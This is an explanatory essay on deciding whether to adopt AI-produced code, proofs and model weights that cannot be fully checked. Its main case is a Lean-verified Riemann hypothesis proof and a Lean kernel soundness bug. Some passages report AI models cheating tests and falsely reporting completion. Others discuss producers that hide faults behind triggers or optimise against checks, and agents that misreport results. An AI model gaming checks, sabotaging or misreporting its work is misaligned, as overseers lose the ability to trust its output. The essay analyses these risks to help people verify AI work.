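# Adopting code, proofs, designs and model weights from more capable AI systems when they cannot be fully checked

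## The decision to use something one cannot fully check

People routinely use things they have not fully checked. Programmers import libraries without reading them, hospitals run scanners whose software nobody on the staff has seen, and mathematicians build on theorems whose proofs only a few specialists have followed. AI systems have made this more common. They now produce programs, proofs, circuit designs and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves), often faster than anyone can read them and sometimes in a form nobody can follow, but someone still has to decide whether to use them.

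An artifact is the finished code, proof, design or set of model weights. The producer is the AI system, person or organisation that made it. The recipient is whoever decides whether to use it and bears at least part of the outcome. In a full audit, the recipient checks every property that matters for the intended use. Most checks are partial, covering only some properties, inputs or parts of the artifact.

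*ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. AI agents wrote software for training and running language models, with each piece tailored to one model and one kind of chip. Across thirteen set-ups, the agents' programs for generating text ran on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a general-purpose program for the same job. An operator can confirm the speed by timing the programs, but establishing that they will give correct output on every request is much harder. He and colleagues point out that each check is evidence only about the properties and conditions it covers.

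### Impossible, too costly, too slow

A full audit can be infeasible in three senses, and they call for different remedies.

In the strictest sense, something cannot be fully checked when no general method of checking it can exist. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. The programming newsletter Computer Things concludes that there can be no perfect bug finder and no perfect checker of backwards compatibility.

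The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes". Take any program M and write a new one that runs M without showing its output and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if M stops, so the tool could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Somebody may still prove that a particular program is sound, and a recipient who can reject artifacts does not need to judge every possible program.

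The more usual obstacle is the effort that checking takes. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document tasks from regulated finance through four AI models and measured how much of the output a person would still have to review to keep remaining errors under 1%. With a plain tool, a person had to review all of it, because nothing in the output indicated where to look. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also recheck its own work lowered the share to 44%, but the limit then held in only 16. Most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real documents would probably need more review. Ahuja concludes that a tool is worth using even at full review where checking takes much less effort than producing, as in copying fields out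 of a contract, but not where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this obstacle to grow. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which stays scarce. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The argument is theoretical and would weaken if AI reduced the cost of checking as quickly as the cost of production.

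A recipient may also have the money for a full audit but not the time, as when a security fix arrives while attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. More money helps only to the extent that reviewers can divide the work.

### The expected-value rule

Let p be the chance that an artifact has a serious fault, B the benefit of using it if it is sound, and L the loss if it is not. Using it is worthwhile when

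(1 − p)B > pL.

Both quantities need a baseline. He and colleagues measure a new program's benefit against whatever would otherwise do the job, which is sensible because the old program may have faults too. They also subtract the cost of building, verifying and maintaining the new one.

Suppose the probability p of a flaw is 1%, the benefit B of using a sound output is 1, and the loss L from using a flawed one is 500. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500, or about −4. A 99% chance of soundness is far too low here, because one failure cancels the gain from 500 successes. The break-even point is p = B/(B + L), which is 1/501, or about 0.2%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the same threshold in terms of soundness. Under its rule, an output that passes a check is accepted only if the probability that it is sound is at least L/(V + L), where V is the benefit.

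If we add a check that catches 95% of faulty artifacts and passes all sound ones, then out of 100,000 artifacts, 50 of the 1,000 faulty ones pass, along with all 99,000 sound ones. An artifact that passes is therefore faulty with probability 50/99,050, about 0.05%, and the expected value of using it rises to about +0.75.

The check could be much weaker and still be good enough. With L at 500, at most 198 of the 1,000 faulty artifacts can slip through before the expected value turns negative, so the check needs to catch only a little over 80% of them. If L were 50,000, fewer than two could slip through, and the check would have to catch more than 99.8%. One therefore can't judge whether a test suite or a review is good enough without first estimating the loss.

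Checking only a sample of an artifact saves effort but catches fewer errors than most people would guess. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, an artifact contains n claims, of which f are false. The recipient checks b of them at random and accepts the artifact if all b are true. If only one claim is false, the chance of missing it equals the share of claims left unchecked. To catch such artifacts 80% of the time, the rate needed in the example above, the recipient must check 80% of the claims.

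This problem gets worse as artifacts grow if the number of faults stays small. Bańka and Chudziak built artifacts out of claims from fact-checking datasets and checked five claims in each. Half of the artifacts were sound, and the other half contained two false claims each. With ten claims per artifact, 22% of the bad ones passed, and an artifact that passed had an 82% chance of being sound. With eighty claims, 88% of the bad ones passed and that chance fell to 53%, compared with 50% before any checking. To keep it at 80%, a reviewer had to check five claims out of ten but forty out of eighty. The experiment assumes that reviewers pick claims at random and never misjudge the ones they read. Reviewers will do better if they know where faults usually occur, and may do worse if the producer knows their habits.

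### Three kinds of producer

The 95% figure describes how the check performs on faults from a particular source. It applies to a new artifact only if the artifact's faults resemble the ones the check was tested on, which depends on who or what produced the artifact.

Honest mistakes occur without regard to what a check covers, so test results mean roughly what they appear to mean. This is the ordinary case in engineering, and many programmers treat AI-written code as if its mistakes were of this kind. For *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls questioned 22 participants at a software design conference in July 2026. The group agreed that existing tests and code-quality tools remain the right safeguard, and one participant said that AI code deserved the same distrust as human code.

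That attitude becomes risky when training or search has optimised the producer's work to pass the check. Training rewards any work that passes, so it can favour moving a fault somewhere the check does not cover if that is easier than removing it. In the extreme case every faulty artifact passes, so p stays at 1% after the check and the expected value is back at about −4, even though the recipient sees the same pass as before.

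*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines AI agents that carry out safety research. It argues that even without deliberate sabotage, training on human approval concentrates the agents' remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper cites developers' own evaluations from spring 2026. On coding tasks with no possible solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29% of samples. These are not rates for everyday work, because impossible tasks are a worst case and both models have since had successors.

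Even without any training, though, a passing artifact is more likely to be faulty when the task is hard. Suppose that only one attempt in 1,000 is sound, and the agent keeps trying until something passes the check. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check lets through about 50 of the 999 faulty ones (5%), along with the sound one. An artifact that passes is then faulty about 98% of the time, compared with 0.05% in the earlier example with the same check. On an easy task, repeated tries don't raise this percentage as long as each is a fresh draw from the same process. A recipient therefore wants to know how many attempts failed before the one on offer, but producers seldom volunteer that.

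A producer may also hide a fault on purpose. In that case p is mostly the chance that the producer is hostile, and passing tests barely lowers it, because a competent saboteur will make sure the artifact passes. A long record of good work is weaker evidence than usual for the same reason. An accidental fault can cause harm at any time, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that fires when the damage is greatest, so the recipient should set L to the worst-case loss, not the average.

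### Bounding the loss

The recipient can also satisfy the rule by reducing L. Suppose they run the artifact in a setting that cuts L from 500 to 50. With p still at 1% and no check, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.5, or about +0.5. At that p, any L below 99 makes the expected value positive.

| Situation | Chance of a serious fault | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 500 | −4.01 |
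| Check, honest mistakes | 0.05% | 500 | +0.75 |
| Same check, producer optimised against it | 1% | 500 | −4.01 |
| No check, loss contained | 1% | 50 | +0.49 |
| Check, honest mistakes, loss contained | 0.05% | 50 | +0.97 |

Some practitioners already reason like this. In a focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues, one participant would accept things without fully understanding them "if I can estimate that the blast radius is more or less [bounded]". The group agreed that the amount of human oversight should depend on criticality, which they understood as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. These correspond loosely to p and L. Another participant reported becoming more frightened as changes got closer to a live system with ten million users. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single 90-minute discussion, mostly among academics, many of whom rated themselves intermediate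 or novice users of AI. Still, it shows that some working software designers accept what they do not understand when they think they can bound the damage, and that they consider this good practice.

Containment can work even if the recipient cannot recognise the fault, but p has to be modest. If the recipient thinks it as likely as not that the producer has planted something, containment has to reduce the loss below the benefit before use makes sense. The barrier also has to hold against this particular producer, and that needs checking too.

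The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage from its own software will count a loss of 50 where society would count 500. It calculates +0.49 and goes ahead, although the total for society is −4.01. Containment would change the company's calculation in the same way, but here the damage is shifted to other people rather than reduced. Catalini and colleagues describe this as an unpriced externality and predict that deploying unverified systems will become rational for individual firms even as hidden risk builds up. Similarly, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), shallow review becomes rational for individual reviewers when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even if they mean to be careful. People engage more when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more vivid to them.

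### Is checking easier than making?

The choice of p rests on an older dispute about whether weaker recipients can check the work of stronger producers at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. Point 30 concerns "pivotal acts", meaning actions large enough to end the danger from other people's unsafe AI. Yudkowsky argues that any such act people cannot already carry out must rely on something the AI knows and they do not, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan. If they could, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use.

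A later point in the list gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the design would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they had never heard of.

The argument holds only if checking an output means tracing all its consequences in the world. Many useful artifacts need much less than that. For example, a small program can confirm that every step of a formal mathematical proof is valid, whether or not anyone understands the proof. The argument also requires that the recipient cannot pick up the missing knowledge from explanations or small trials, yet the thirteenth-century observer could switch the machine on. Learning this way fails if the producer means harm or if the first trial is irreversible, and Yudkowsky thinks both are likely for a pivotal act. The argument is therefore strongest for a single enormous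 action by a system that may be hostile, and has little bearing on a faster program for running language models.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. For example, someone who could never design a processor can run programs on one and time them. He also rejected the idea that everything must depend on one pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions to safety research, each of which people could assess separately.

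This carries over to AI only if the conditions that make checking easy in ordinary research persist. Engineers can usually experiment, ask for explanations and send work back, and people mostly delegate the kinds of work they can judge. Ordinary review is also useful even when referees catch only half of all bad papers, but in the example above, a check with the same catch rate leaves the expected value at about −1.5.

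John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that verification is easier than generation. Its defenders often appeal to the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Wentworth objected that NP, roughly speaking, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture does not cover other problems. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

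A recipient can ask for a program that clearly stops and reject anything else. So the counterexample matters only if the recipient must accept whatever arrives, or if the producer can make a bad program look clearly good. Honest mistakes rarely have that effect, but a hostile producer would aim for it. The producer would need to hide only one flaw, while the recipient would have to look everywhere. Once somebody points a flaw out, other people can usually confirm it, so many researchers hope to use a second AI to find the first one's flaws. That depends on the two AIs not sharing blind spots, a risk Catalini and colleagues warn of. Bowkis and colleagues note that models with common weights and training data will tend to err together.

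*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares analysis, which means finding true statements about a program, with verification, which means checking a statement that someone else has supplied. It shows that analysis is harder in terms of what is computable. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem that covers both, so even verification is impossible in general.

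Wentworth later explained the disagreement in a similar way. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking is "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than making, and reports that the two would mostly agree if this one assumption changed. The expected-value rule supports that diagnosis, because it does not include the relative difficulty of checking and making. It compares how many faults remain after the check with B/(B + L). A check that costs a hundredth as much as production can still leave far too many faults, and one that costs more than production can be worth the money.

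### The recipient's options

A recipient can refuse the artifact, wait, use it within limits or use it fully. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people treat AI-generated text, lets its simulated readers only accept, verify or discard the text. They choose the option with the highest expected utility given their trust in the source, the stakes and the effort they have left. The simulation sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations. It leaves out limited use, which matters more for software and physical designs than for text because recipients can restrict what the software or design is able to affect.

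Refusal has a value of zero because the benefit is defined as what the artifact adds over the alternative. It is the right choice when no practical measure lowers p or L enough. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, it is the only choice for the largest AI outputs.

Waiting can provide more information, either from further checks or from the experience of people who adopted earlier. In the example above, a delay that would expose 95% of faults is worthwhile if the loss from waiting is less than about three quarters of the benefit. Waiting reveals little about a fault that stays dormant until someone triggers it, and it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for others to go first.

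Limited use usually sacrifices some benefit too. With p at 1% and the loss held to 50, the artifact must still deliver about half of its original benefit to be worth running. In the essay *Rely or Adopt* (2026), the programmer Douglas Orr gives a practical version of limited use. A programmer can rely on code through a narrow interface, knowing what it should do without reading the inside, or take it over completely by reading, understanding and usually rewriting it. Trouble comes from copying code in, skipping the tests and patching it when something breaks. AI-written code can be relied on in the first way if it sits behind a clean interface like an outside library, ideally with a slower trusted version to compare it with. Orr admits, however, that he has never kept this up in a long-lived project without eventually reading the code. As other things come to depend on the artifact, limits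 that were easy to set on the first day tend to loosen, and L rises.

With full use, the rule must again use the uncontained loss. In the example, p must then be below 0.2%. Passing the check is evidence that p is that low only to the extent that the producer could not tailor its work to the check.

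## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, except for a well-understood family called the trivial zeros. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives an equivalent statement about counting primes, which he finds easier to understand. The hypothesis implies that the true number of primes up to n differs by little more than √n from the number expected if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

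On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

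*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length, but the note gives only fragments of the mathematics. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He held back a written version because he considered it unreadable, and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*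 (Landymore, 2026).

Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. But a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that it was correct.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its community library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, so Alpöge's proof is about seven times as long as the library it builds on.

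Proofs in Lean are objects that a program can inspect. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When such a function h is applied to a proof p, Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, works out what h requires and what p proves, and confirms that the two match. A proof of "for every number n, P(n)" is also a function, and it returns a proof of P(n) for whichever n it receives. The kernel has a fixed list of rules like these and applies them to every step, however many there are.

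Lean code consists largely of commands, called tactics, that search for these functions instead of spelling them out. A tactic, or an AI that writes tactics, can have bugs or guess wildly without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

A proof also needs starting assumptions, or axioms. Alpöge's main theorems depend on Lean's three standard ones: two statements that imply each other are equal, an element can be chosen from anything known to be non-empty, and related objects become equal when grouped into classes. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, but this adds an extra axiom to the list Lean prints, which reveals the gap.

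After Lean compiles the code, another tool can export all the definitions and finished proofs as plain data. The export for this proof is 61.6 GB. Because it contains only data, other checkers can read it without running any code that Claude wrote.

An ordinary test suite passes some faulty work, and a producer that keeps trying will eventually find some. A kernel without bugs accepts no faulty proof, so the number of attempts Claude threw away doesn't matter. But the kernel only establishes that some formal statement follows from the axioms. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the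 kernel. The communities' certificate contains a separate answer to each.

### Is the statement right?

Only a person can answer this, but there is little to read. The main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and fits on two lines. It gives the name `RiemannHypothesis` to a proposition with five parts, which are, in order and without some of Lean's punctuation:

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
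- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, since Lean's natural numbers start at 0. These are the trivial zeros. Without this clause the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is 1/2.

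*The Twenty Lines*, by Artificial Wasteland, recounts how the formal statement came to exclude 1. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has an arbitrary value at 1, about −0.977. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value isn't 0, the versions with and without the exclusion are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

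Buzzard gives a simpler example of a bad statement. Someone might formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. That looks right, but a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles in Lean, although no proof of it could.

A claimed proof therefore exposes mistakes that make the statement false, but not mistakes that make it too easy to prove. The main risk in the Riemann definition is that its conditions exclude too much, and they exclude only the trivial zeros and the point 1.

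The reader must also trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which those two lines do not show. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it, and Mathlib contains proofs that the function has expected properties, including the trivial zeros. It also helps that the definition predates the proof and that Claude had no part in choosing it.

Four other theorems in the release are a restatement of the hypothesis and three versions of the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge's release supplied these statements itself, so they need closer reading. Two of them cover only numbers whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that excluding 0 matters, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann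 hypothesis" for a claim about a much wider class of functions, which the release does not cover.

### Does the code compile?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the proof on the day it came out. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the library.

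Compiling a proof this long can be difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic had announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own, and it contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he ran it in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

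A reviewer who borrows the producer's machine has to trust that machine too. This mattered less for the Riemann proof, since dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file. One link to the producer remained, because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did the mathematician Michael Rubinstein in a separate check at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). An agent could in principle misreport a result, but Sutherland published the export, its digital fingerprints and the commands for rerunning the checks, and Rubinstein published his scripts, so others can check the results without relying on the agent's report.

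### Does it prove that statement?

Code that compiles may still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean file can introduce new names and notation, so a library written to deceive could end with a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis but refers to something trivial.

The Lean reference manual recommends a tool called comparator when a proof's author may be malicious. The recipient writes the statement they want proved in a separate file, called the challenge, on a machine they trust. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge and runs the kernel on the proof. According to the tool's documentation on Lean's package site, passing every check guarantees that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts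 it. This guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the code cannot escape from the sandbox.

For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Both comparator and a second program, con-leche, found that the statements matched. Con-leche's comparison covered 51,692 definitions and theorems on the challenge side, because two statements are the same only if everything they refer to is the same.

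### Could it exploit a bug in the kernel?

In July 2026 a kernel bug had let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so the worry was practical. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove a false statement, though he saw no sign of that here.

The remedy was to run several checkers. A false proof would then have to get past all of them, which is hard if different people wrote them in different languages. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had these results:

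| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted |
| nanoda, in the language Rust | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | Full export, 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
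| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | Still running |

Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

Separately written kernels protect against programming mistakes, but they would all share any flaw in Lean's logic. Con-leche and con-ron also address this, because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

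The certificate of 21 November listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but the next morning Maier still described those runs as unfinished. This mattered little, since the same kernel had already accepted every compiled module. On 26 November a shorter proof of the same theorems passed comparator with all six kernels, including Lean's two, after five hours. Rubinstein had to run comparator without the sandbox because his computing cluster does not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox.

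### When the statement is the weak point

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and was already in Mathlib. Buzzard found a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and someone would have to check those lines before judging a proof of it.

The company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and it raises a similar difficulty. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem is in an AI-generated library, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of these are definitions that the theorem's meaning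 depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he thought the existence of a proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

That evidence guards against one sort of error. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would omit the real one, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it could compile. But a definition loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still compile. Somebody therefore needs to read the 5,600 lines, which is a large job but a small fraction of the work of reading the proof.

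The case for accepting Anthropic's Fermat proof is much stronger. According to Anthropic's technical account of the project, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, so a human recipient wrote the specification and Claude wrote everything else. Anyone who accepts that line and the checks can accept the result, whatever they think of the other 13 million lines.

Sometimes the theorem in the code is not the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of those 290, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered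 the main results, so this was not deception. Still, a reader who assumed that any paper with Lean code had its main theorem proved in Lean would have been wrong about these papers.

Even when the main theorem matches, the written argument may differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, even though the argument it was given was wrong.

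Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different infinite series. They accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code provides no assurance about the written proof. A mathematician can therefore safely cite the blow-up theorem, but should check the paper's lemma before using it elsewhere.

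Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's release did not have this problem, because there was no written proof for the code to differ from.

### A true theorem without an explanation

Many uses of the Riemann hypothesis require only that it be true. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then X" now gives X outright. Volunteers soon used Lean to combine Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation and obtain Robin's inequality. By this inequality, the sum of the divisors of any n above 5,040 is less than e^γ n ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. The combined proof also passed comparator, and the volunteers did not need to understand why the hypothesis is true.

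In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested", or understood, they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, followed by a Navier–Stokes paper that was readable in principle but needed more work. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker result, that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line with real part 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already unpacked that argument.

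A readable proof can still be unreliable, though. On the day Alpöge published, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

Aaronson bet that Alpöge's proof would stand. He noted that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn. This is encouraging, but the record is short, and someone has to find an error before a result is retracted, which is less likely when nobody can read the proof. The checks on the proof are better evidence than this record. Aaronson also expected that mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this would probably take years.

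How much that lack matters depends on what one wants from mathematics. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, wrote six weeks before the release that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. He knows how much work that reliability used to take, because the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years. By his standard, the Riemann proof provides most of what one could ask for.

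Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a different view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay about the OpenAI papers. Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians traditionally come to know a result by looking for flaws in it until they are convinced, which also corrects their intuitions. A certificate automates the search for flaws but doesn't correct the reader's intuitions.

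This appeal to authority is unusual because anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a fast machine can rerun con-leche in a few minutes. Mathematicians also rely on colleagues for long proofs they have not read, but they can usually ask someone who understands the argument, and in November 2026 nobody understood this one.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By that definition, Alpöge did not release a proof. Their objection does not bear on whether the theorem is true, or on any use that depends only on its truth. It is a stronger objection for people who hoped to learn methods they could apply to other problems.

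Mathematicians could at least rework the formal proof safely. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but this was expected to remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the compact edition compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, compared with 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine for the original.

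The same checkers could check the new proof from scratch, so it did not matter how much Claude had changed. Most software would need a new round of testing after an AI rewrote it on this scale. One small gap remained because the rewrite uses a newer version of Mathlib. The text of the five statements is the same, but some of the underlying definitions have changed, and Sutherland acknowledged that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

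Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

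## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Four months before the Riemann proof, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and a second checker that another programmer had written in a different language. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and to triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

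Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have proved any statement, including the Collatz conjecture itself. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

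According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, an essay by two formal-methods specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas, Kumar published the false proof as part of the launch of his company, which uses a rival checker he co-wrote. They add that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. Reviewers could therefore catch what the software missed, but nobody reads a proof of 17 million lines closely enough to do the same.

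### Two unrelated mistakes

The official kernel had a bug in how it handled definitions of data types. It rewrites some complicated definitions into a simpler form, and in certain cases this removed part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. Nanoda did check that part, but it lacked a check on one kind of expression. In Kumar's proof, the part that the official kernel did not check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

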